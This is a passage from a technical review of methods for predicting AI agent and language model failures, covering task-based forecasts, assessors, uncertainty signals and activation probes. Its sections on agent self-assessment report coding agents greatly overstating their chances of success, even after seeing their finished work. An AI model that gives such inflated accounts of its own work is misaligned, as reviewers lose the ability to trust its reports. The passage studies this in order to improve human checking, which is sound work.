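A rank correlation of 0.4 is modest. In a second comparison with slightly different data splits, the correlation was 0.45 on familiar benchmarks and 0.28 on unseen ones. The predictor put 68% of task pairs in the right order on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation also varied a lot across unseen benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the predictor was probably useless on some of them.

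Forecasting also uses tokens. Krsteski and Meyer calculate that their features take 25 times fewer tokens than running agents ten times on every task, which is a large saving for somebody designing a benchmark. But on the same assumptions, a forecast takes about 40,000 tokens and a single run about 100,000, so a team that plans to run its agent only once would use 40% more tokens if it forecast every task. The cost in money would rise by less than that, because some of the extra tokens go through small, cheap models.

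### Assessors and ADeLe

An *assessor* is a separate model trained to predict whether an AI system will succeed on a given case. People are bad at predicting this themselves. In a public challenge run by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, they were only marginally better than chance at guessing which questions GPT-4 would get right.

Assessors that learn directly from the text of past questions tend to do badly on new kinds of question. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which instead describes each question by the abilities it demands. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. GPT-4o rates each question on every scale,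 from 0 for no demand to 5 or more, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use the Sally–Anne test as an example. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for understanding other minds, but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

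Running a model on ADeLe's 16,108 questions produces an *ability profile*, with one ability for each scale. An ability of 4 means that the model should solve about half the questions at level 4. For example, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It gets 90.5% on school mathematics problems, which typically rate 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, but only 13.3% on olympiad problems, which rate around 4 or 5. Unlike an ability from IRT, an ability in this profile doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

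To predict individual answers, the researchers trained a separate assessor for each of 15 models. Each assessor is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and its only inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUROC was 0.84 on questions similar to the training data, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. The assessors were well calibrated, with average gaps between predicted and observed success rates of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively.

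A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the 0.84 but reached only 0.79 on new tasks, and lost much more on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip.

Differences between benchmarks can inflate these figures, though differences between models don't, because each assessor covers only one model. GPT-4o answered 99% of ADeLe's date arithmetic questions correctly and 27% of its chemistry questions, so an assessor could predict fairly well just by recognizing the type of question. This ability is useful to a team with a similar mix of tasks, but less useful to one whose tasks are all alike.

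The bigger limitation is that Zhou and colleagues tested language models answering questions, rather than agents, and their strongest model was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. According to the preprint, AUROC fell more on new benchmarks for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (0.01 to 0.06), which is discouraging because today's leading agents use reasoning models. The researchers mainly blame their data, which has few questions hard enough to challenge the best models and doesn't cover every combination of demands. If they are right, a broader set of questions would help.

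### Which past failures to learn from

Research on image recognition suggests that an assessor learns more from some failures than from others. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) train a "mentor" network to predict the errors of a "mentee", a network that classifies images. The mentor receives the same image as the mentee and has two outputs. One imitates the probabilities the mentee gives to each possible label, and the other predicts whether the mentee's answer is right. Training gradually shifts emphasis from the first output to the second.

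Han and Zhang trained mentors to predict a mentee's errors, using its results on ordinary images, images with added blur or noise, and adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause a mistake. The mentors trained on adversarial images were the most accurate on average across all three types of image. This may be because adversarial images lie close to the line between what the mentee gets right and wrong. A mentor trained on one mentee could also predict the errors of another, which fits the finding that agents largely agree on which tasks are hard.

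A team could try something similar with an agent by making small changes to tasks it solves until it fails, and adding those failures to the training data. It is unclear whether this would work, because Han and Zhang studied only image classifiers and made their adversarial images using the mentee's internal parameters, which users of a commercial agent don't have.

### How much work a team can accept unchecked

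*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical measure than AUROC, which doesn't show how much work a team can safely leave unchecked. The team sets the highest error rate it will tolerate in the work it accepts, and the measure is the largest share of cases it can accept without exceeding that rate. In selective prediction, this is called coverage at a fixed selective risk.

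Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. It fails 3% of the 400 easy tasks, 15% of the 400 medium ones and 50% of the 200 hard ones, and the team's forecast puts every task in the right group. Overall, the agent fails 17.2% of the tasks.

| Highest tolerated error rate | Tasks accepted unchecked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 100% |
| 10% | All easy and medium, 20 hard | 82% |
| 5% | All easy, 80 medium | 48% |
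| 2% | None | 0% |

The AUROC is 0.80 in every row, but the forecast's value depends on the failure rate the team will tolerate. It is valuable at 5% and 10%, because the team could not accept any tasks without it. At 2% it is useless, because even the easy tasks fail more often than that.

The assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested were much weaker than this. They paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each, on a large set of multiple-choice questions. Most assessors were close to guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The strongest pairs could accept a good share of the questions at an error tolerance of 20%, which is not hard when the best model is right 75% of the time. The share fell sharply at 10% and was near zero for tolerances below 5%. It was also lower on a second benchmark that the assessors had not seen in training. These assessors used only basic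 representations of the text, so richer features such as ADeLe's ratings might work better.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst mistakes of the best assessor for GPT-4o. The questions it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would get right were short, and many looked straightforward, while those it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would get wrong were very long. The assessor may have been using length as a sign of difficulty, though ten questions are too few to prove much.

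### Errors on easy tasks

Ideally, a team would find tasks so easy that the agent never gets them wrong. In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such tasks by testing 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They rated each question by how hard people would expect it to be. The models made more errors on harder questions, but they made some on even the easiest ones. Larger models improved mainly on harder questions. The one exception was GPT-4, which answered almost all of the easier science questions correctly.

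The newest of those models dates from 2023, so the result is out of date. Later models do much better on easy material. In the ADeLe results, GPT-4o was correct about 99% of the time on the easiest benchmarks. But ADeLe also found that success declines gradually as demands rise, so there is no obvious level of demand below which a team can stop checking.

Some newer failures have little to do with how difficult the task is. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve language models used to automate part of medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several models made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed completely in at least one other, even though a difficulty score would have marked the work as safe.

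To find out whether a current agent makes no errors on some class of tasks, a team has to test it on the team's own work, and that takes a lot of checking. If a team checks 300 randomly chosen easy tasks and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

### Building a forecast from past results

A team first needs a log of past tasks that records each task's description, the agent that attempted it and whether the result passed a reliable check. The simplest forecast is the failure rate for each kind of task. The team can also have a language model rate every task against a dozen or so fixed questions, and fit a logistic regression that predicts failure from the ratings. The regression can also include measurements of the code the agent will have to change. The team should then test the forecast on later tasks by the same agent, and keep the ratings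 and measurements only if they predict failure better than the simple failure rates do.

The log stays useful when the team changes agents. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. They predicted results for combinations that were not in the training data, though each model and scaffold appeared there separately. The AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.852 and 0.839 when using only each task's past success rate. The tasks were already in the training data, so task difficulty seems to carry over well from one agent to another.

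The new agent's ability is also fairly quick to estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, adding up the two parts gave a starting estimate as good as one from running about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate made little difference. The method can't supply a starting estimate for an entirely new model, so the team would have to run those tasks.

Comparing the forecast with the results can also expose faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer describe a Django task that their predictor rated about average for its benchmark, although only 9% of attempts succeeded. An OpenAI audit had already found that the task's description left out necessary information. This is a single example, but a team could easily check the tasks that fail much more often than expected and fix a bad description or test instead of blaming the agent.

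Forecasts are much less accurate on new kinds of work. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth, the best AUROC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 from predicting with the model's average success rate. Even the higher scores relied on tests and reference solutions. A company's private codebase is at least as unfamiliar to a predictor trained on public benchmarks as that fourth benchmark was, so the team should expect a rank correlation closer to Krsteski and Meyer's 0.23 than to their 0.40 until it has enough of its own results.

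## Predicting errors from the agent's own uncertainty

A forecast based on a task's description doesn't account for how the agent responds to the task. The agent's uncertainty might improve the forecast, since a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question often varies between several answers. A team can measure uncertainty without access to the model's internal activations by reading the probabilities the model gives to its words, asking it how confident it is, or running it several times and comparing the results.

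### Four signals and what they cost

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A simple failure score is the average of −ln(*p*) over an answer, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token it chose. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.38, while four tokens at 0.9 score 0.11. Adding up the logarithms instead would make answers look doubtful just for being long. Lin and colleagues point out that averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

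Token probabilities partly reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the facts. *P(True)* is a closer measure of whether the answer is right. The model judges whether its own answer is true, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". Token probabilities take little or no extra computation, but most commercial services don't expose them, as Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

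*Stated confidence* is the model's answer when a prompt asks how likely it is to be right. It takes about one extra line of output and works with any model. Token probabilities, if available, can make it more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that stops the model after "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 means 0.85. If the model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.89.

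*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten samples give the same answer, the agreement is 0.7. Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as drawing one, and the method requires a way to tell which answers are the same.

*Semantic entropy* deals with that problem by grouping the samples by meaning, usually with the help of another model. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

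*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of samples in each group. The entropy is 0 if every sample means the same thing, and 1 bit if the samples split evenly between two meanings. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each.

| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "The capital of France is Paris" (3) | 1.57 | 0 |
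| Capital of Australia | "Canberra" (4), "Sydney" (3), "It's Sydney" (3) | 1.57 | 0.97 |

The wordings are equally varied, but only the second question involves any doubt about the answer. Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Both sampling methods are harder to use with agents. Ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 calls to the model instead of 50. Grouping the samples is also harder, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, two very different edits may fix the same bug, and two almost identical commands may delete different folders. And if an agent varies between several good ways to do a task, high entropy isn't a sign that it's wrong.

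### How the signals do on single questions

On single questions, a model's stated confidence predicts errors well for the little compute it takes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics when the model states its confidence once. Taking eight samples and averaging the confidence of the ones that gave the most common answer raised this to 0.814. In other subjects the gain was only about 0.04, and most of it came from the first five samples. Agreement between samples, used alone, did not outperform stated confidence with up to eight samples.

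In a smaller test with less encouraging results, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 difficult science questions, using the older model GPT-4.1 mini. No signal was clearly the best, and none was reliable enough to use alone.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and leading models differ widely in how often they do so. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures a guessing rate, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share to which it gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55%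 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

On 400 questions it didn't answer correctly, a model with Argon's guessing rate would give 16 wrong answers, and one with Astra's would give 236. Astra has this higher guessing rate even though its accuracy is the second-highest of any model on the same test. The figures cover factual recall rather than agents' work, and the OpenAI models ran at maximum effort while the Google models ran at high effort. But the gap is so large that a team relying on its agent to admit ignorance should retest whether it does so whenever the team changes models.

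### Why confidence in each step doesn't add up

Because errors at different steps are correlated, even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step can give a wrong forecast for the run. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the agent states 50% confidence in each step, it is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives a forecast of 25% for the run. But if both steps depend on whether the agent understood the request, they succeed or fail together, and the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step works only when the first one fails, the run never succeeds.

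The general formula for two steps is:

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two steps' chances of success, and *ρ* is the correlation between their successes. The agent's confidence in each step contains no information about *ρ*.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on 512 runs by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as good if it did not move the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of having no bad step, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%.

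Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives too low an estimate for the whole run when the steps' outcomes are positively correlated. Overconfidence makes the estimate too high, and the effect compounds. An agent that states 95% confidence in steps that succeed 90% of the time is off by only five points per step, but over 20 independent steps its stated confidence multiplies to 36%, about three times the true 12%. Multiplying also assumes that one bad step ruins the run, but agents can often retry a failed command. Asking the agent how confident it is in the whole run is simpler.

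### Asking agents whether they will succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the run, the second agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. After the run, it could also see the finished change. In one version, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROCs in brackets.

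| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were badly overconfident before and after the run. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after seeing its finished work, and before the run it was almost certain it would succeed on every task. Newer models have since replaced these three and may be less overconfident.

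Estimates made after the run separated good work from bad no better than those made before it. AUROC was slightly lower after the run for all three models, although 100 tasks are too few to establish a difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible change reassures the reviewing agent. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because it might not find the setting's exact name without documentation. After seeing a change that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

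Confidence usually fell during a run, but the drop did not predict failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and the drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded than in those that failed.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount whether the run had succeeded or failed, so subtracting 12 points from every estimate would have had much the same effect. For the other two models, they fell further on failed runs and the AUROC rose, though not by enough to rule out chance. In one task, the ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs noticed that another function would drop the new field from the output, and gave the fix 25%. Looking for bugs also raised the average cost of a review from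 $0.23 to $0.52.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem. In a small test with GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini, every combination of author and reviewer was overconfident, and both models gave higher estimates to GPT's changes than to Gemini's.

A better question can also reveal why an agent is unsure. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" might be unsure because many shirts are similar or because it doesn't know the user's size. Matsnev asks the agent for two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action, and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. If the second number is high, the agent asks the user for details. Matsnev tested this with five models on a version of ALFWorld in which half of the tasks lacked necessary information. The F1 score for deciding when to ask was 73% higher than with a single confidence number.

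### Ranking matters more than calibration

An agent's stated confidence can help a reviewer choose what to check even when the agent is overconfident. Suppose it states 95% confidence in changes that are correct 80% of the time, and 85% in changes that are correct 40% of the time. Both numbers are too high, but a reviewer who starts with the 85% group is still starting with the changes most likely to be wrong.

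A team with enough past results can also correct the agent's estimates. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary post-run estimates into observed success rates. This cut the average gap between the two from 42 percentage points to 1. But the estimates stayed in the same order, so their AUROC was still 0.58.

Even a weak ranking helps reviewers find more faults. The team with 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, has time to read 200. If the scores of faulty and sound changes follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.62, the 200 changes ranked most likely to be faulty would include about 32 of the faulty ones, compared with 20 in a random 200. Reviewers who catch 70% of the faults they read would then find about 23 instead of 14. Skimming all 1,000 changes would be better if it found a quarter of the faults, or 25.

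Stated confidence should also be compared with scores that take even less computation. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the run was to succeed, and compared the answers with a score based only on the step number. They used ALFWorld and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They calculated the AUROCs on steps pooled from all the runs.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Stated confidence | Step number alone |
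|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts failure well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing runs continue towards the 50-step limit. Llama's confidence was misleading because it rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to more than 83% in the last ten, when most of the runs still going were failures.

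Correcting Llama's numbers made them almost perfectly calibrated, but only by turning them into a nearly constant forecast of 11%, the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. A team that looked only at calibration would have chosen this score, although it doesn't help predict which runs will fail.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a different result on the HotpotQA questions. Its stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, even though the model was more overconfident than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions. Lin and colleagues present these experiments to demonstrate how to evaluate confidence, not to determine which method is best. It is therefore worth comparing stated confidence with the step number on the team's own tasks before relying on it. Some probes of internal activations beat stated confidence, but they require access to the model.

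### Training an agent to predict its own failure

If agents are poor judges of their own chances, training might improve them. Hathidara (2026) tries this in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the agent states the chance that its run will succeed. Once the outcome is known, the training rewards each statement by this formula:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

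Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *Y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. In a failed run, stating 0.9 earns 0.19, while stating 0.2 earns 0.96. Over many runs, the agent earns the most by stating the true probability of success.

Hathidara first trained and tested the agent on recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table compares the pooled AUROC of the agent's stated confidence with that of a formula using only the step number and the length of its output.

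| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training helped in all three environments, but the simple formula still did better in two of them. The trained confidence does contain information beyond step number and output length, since it remained well above chance after Hathidara removed the part those two could explain.

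To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara also trained it on live ALFWorld runs, with several attempts at each task. In the first three steps, where the step number doesn't help predict failure, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the details of the reward. The within-task AUROC didn't clearly change, going from 0.606 to between 0.585 and 0.661. The agent had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but had not become better at recognizing which attempts at the same task would fail. Results on TextWorld were more promising, as the within-task AUROC for the first three steps rose by 0.07.

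In ALFWorld, the average calibration gap fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from learning to state low confidence, since only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs.

The training on recorded runs also made the agent's token probabilities a less reliable predictor of success. Before training, the uncertainty in those probabilities predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence in all three environments. Afterwards, it did worse than chance in TextWorld and WebShop, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43, because it was now lowest on steps from failing runs. A team that fine-tunes its agent therefore has to retest any score based on token probabilities.

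### Whether agents catch their own bugs

An agent can't express doubt about a problem that hasn't occurred to it. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens. They collected 212 cases from real software projects in which a developer's change introduced a defect that somebody fixed a median of 88 days later. They gave agents the original task, then tested whether the agents completed it and whether they avoided the defect.

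Across eleven models, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks on average but managed both in only 14.8% of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed both in 24.5%. When five models were told about the defect and asked to fix it, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so the difficulty was mostly in noticing the defect.

One task was to swap two operations in a Python library. The new order made the code read some data twice, but users often supplied the data in a form that Python can read only once. All eleven models missed this problem, which a one-line change prevents. The human developers also missed the defect in this and every other case in the benchmark, so the results don't show that agents are worse than people at foreseeing defects.

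Patel and colleagues then tried two ways to make three of the models more careful. One was a prompt to consider edge cases during the work, and the other was a self-review afterwards, in which the agent could change its code. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without the defect.

| Model | Ordinary run | Prompt about edge cases | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
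| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% / 18% | 83% / 32% | 70% / 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% / 25% | 75% / 33% | 68% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% / 17% | 45% / 14% | 57% / 18% |

Self-review helped all three models avoid more defects, though Sonnet 5 barely improved. But it also broke work that had been correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on the original tasks fell by 15 percentage points. The prompt about edge cases gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 a better tradeoff between avoiding defects and completing the original tasks, but it made Sonnet 5 worse at both.

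A team could probably avoid some of this damage by having the reviewing agent list suspected defects without editing the code, and by rerunning the tests after each fix. Patel and colleagues didn't try this, but their results suggest that people should spend review time looking for defects and leave most repairs to the agent, which can usually fix a problem once someone has described it.

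## Predicting errors from the model's internal activations

Stated confidence and repeated sampling use only what a model outputs. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can also read the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes to produce each token. A probe turns these numbers into a failure score with little extra computation. Many published probes have AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9, but methods that read only the task or the model's text sometimes do about as well.

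### How to build a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long, called the activation. To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a token, records the activation there for many tasks, and labels each activation by whether the model's answer was right. A simple classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the label from the activation.

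Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this with 444 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, read each problem, and Di Cicco recorded the 2,560 numbers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The model's programs then passed their tests 40% of the time. Di Cicco compressed the activations and fitted a logistic regression:

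P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the compressed activation, *w* contains a weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The AUROC was 0.88 on problems left out of training.

An even simpler probe takes the average activation for correct answers and the average for wrong ones, then scores a new activation by its position along the line between them. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The direction from wrong to correct is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). An activation of (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 1.4. An activation of (1.5, 1) scores −0.6, so a reviewer should check that answer first.

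In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, predictions from early layers were poor, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. Researchers should choose the layer using only the training tasks, because picking the one that does best on the test tasks inflates the measured performance.

### Controls for simpler explanations

A probe can learn anything that correlates with failure, including prompt length. In Di Cicco's experiment, prompt length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.66. Di Cicco then subtracted the part of each activation that length could predict linearly, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.84, so length explains little of its performance.

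A tougher control is to predict failures from the task's wording alone. Di Cicco didn't test this, but Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. On LiveCodeBench, a classifier given only a list of the words and phrases in each problem scored above 0.8 for some small models. The comparison is rough, because they used other models and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts worked. But it suggests that a team could get much of Di Cicco's 0.88 without using the model's activations.

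Shuffling the labels tests the procedure, because a probe trained on randomly reassigned labels should do no better than chance. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers. Guessing would be right 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin couldn't find out why. When this happens, the accuracy with shuffled labels is a safer baseline than the theoretical chance rate.

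All attempts at the same task must also stay together, in either the training data or the test data. Kirin had to correct earlier results because material from the same source had ended up in both. Kirin also had to fix a predictor that combined activations with simple features such as answer length. The predictor compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of these features, which left the simple features with almost no weight. It then scored about the same as one using activations alone, so its score couldn't show how well the two kinds of information work together.

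### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on general trivia could predict errors on other subjects. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the activation at the end of each question. They compared the probe with an assessor trained on text embeddings of the questions and with the models' stated confidence. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

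| Test questions | Probe | Text assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same type as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text assessor was slightly better than the probe, so activations offered no advantage on familiar material. But the assessor got much worse on most of the new subjects, while the probe's performance mostly stayed steady. A probe may therefore be most useful to a team whose agent often gets new kinds of factual question.

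The trivia probe was nearly useless on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results by training probes on mathematics problems, with average AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 for three small models. This suggests the trivia probe failed mainly because what it learned didn't transfer to mathematics. A team should therefore train its probe on the kind of work it wants to check.

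### Longer reasoning weakens the forecast

A probe that reads only the prompt has to predict the result of everything the model does afterwards. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how this affects reasoning models by running GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. For each problem, they took the most common of five answers. The table shows averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

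| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the linear probe got worse at predicting which ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still in the activations but in a form that a linear probe can't easily extract, since a small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort. That explanation is shaky because the network did worse than the linear probe at medium effort, and much worse when the researchers used both to rank competition problems by the model's success rate.

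Their results on code also suggest that weak models' errors are easier to predict. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.91 for a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 14% of the LiveCodeBench problems, but 0.69 for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which solved 79%. Di Cicco's model solved 40% of its problems, so a team using a leading model would probably get a lower AUROC than Di Cicco's 0.88.

Reading activations after the reasoning has begun might help. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. But half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and one of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. For that model, knowing only whether a problem was easy or hard would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among easy problems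 and 0.72 among hard ones. Bulut rebuilt this probe and found it no better than chance at comparing attempts at the same problem.

### What activations add to the text

A probe that passes these controls may still be redundant if a team can get the same information from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They built the best predictor they could from everything except activations, including the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added a probe and measured how much the AUROC rose.

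The experiments used two small models and two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalog identifiers for a described software weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test.

| Task and model | Everything except activations | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
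| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The probes added least on the identifier task, where they looked strongest on their own. Other information already predicted those errors almost perfectly, and looking up each identifier in the catalog would find them all. The probes added more on the multiple-choice test, though Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the other predictor was also given the model's full written answer. The AUROC for activations alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe is worth adding to existing checks.

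Kirin compared a probe with models trained to read the same text. The probe read activations from the first 48 tokens of a small research model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by that point. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. DeBERTa, an older language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the prompt and those 48 tokens, scored 0.770. The difference between the probe and DeBERTa is too small to show that either is better. But DeBERTa was less stable. Its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last.

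On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same puzzle. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 test pairs. This is rare evidence that a probe can detect a bad run, but a simple classifier using the words in those 48 tokens scored 75%. The probe succeeded mainly on pairs where the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, so it may have detected signs of haste. On GSM8K, the probe scored 53%, which is consistent with guessing.

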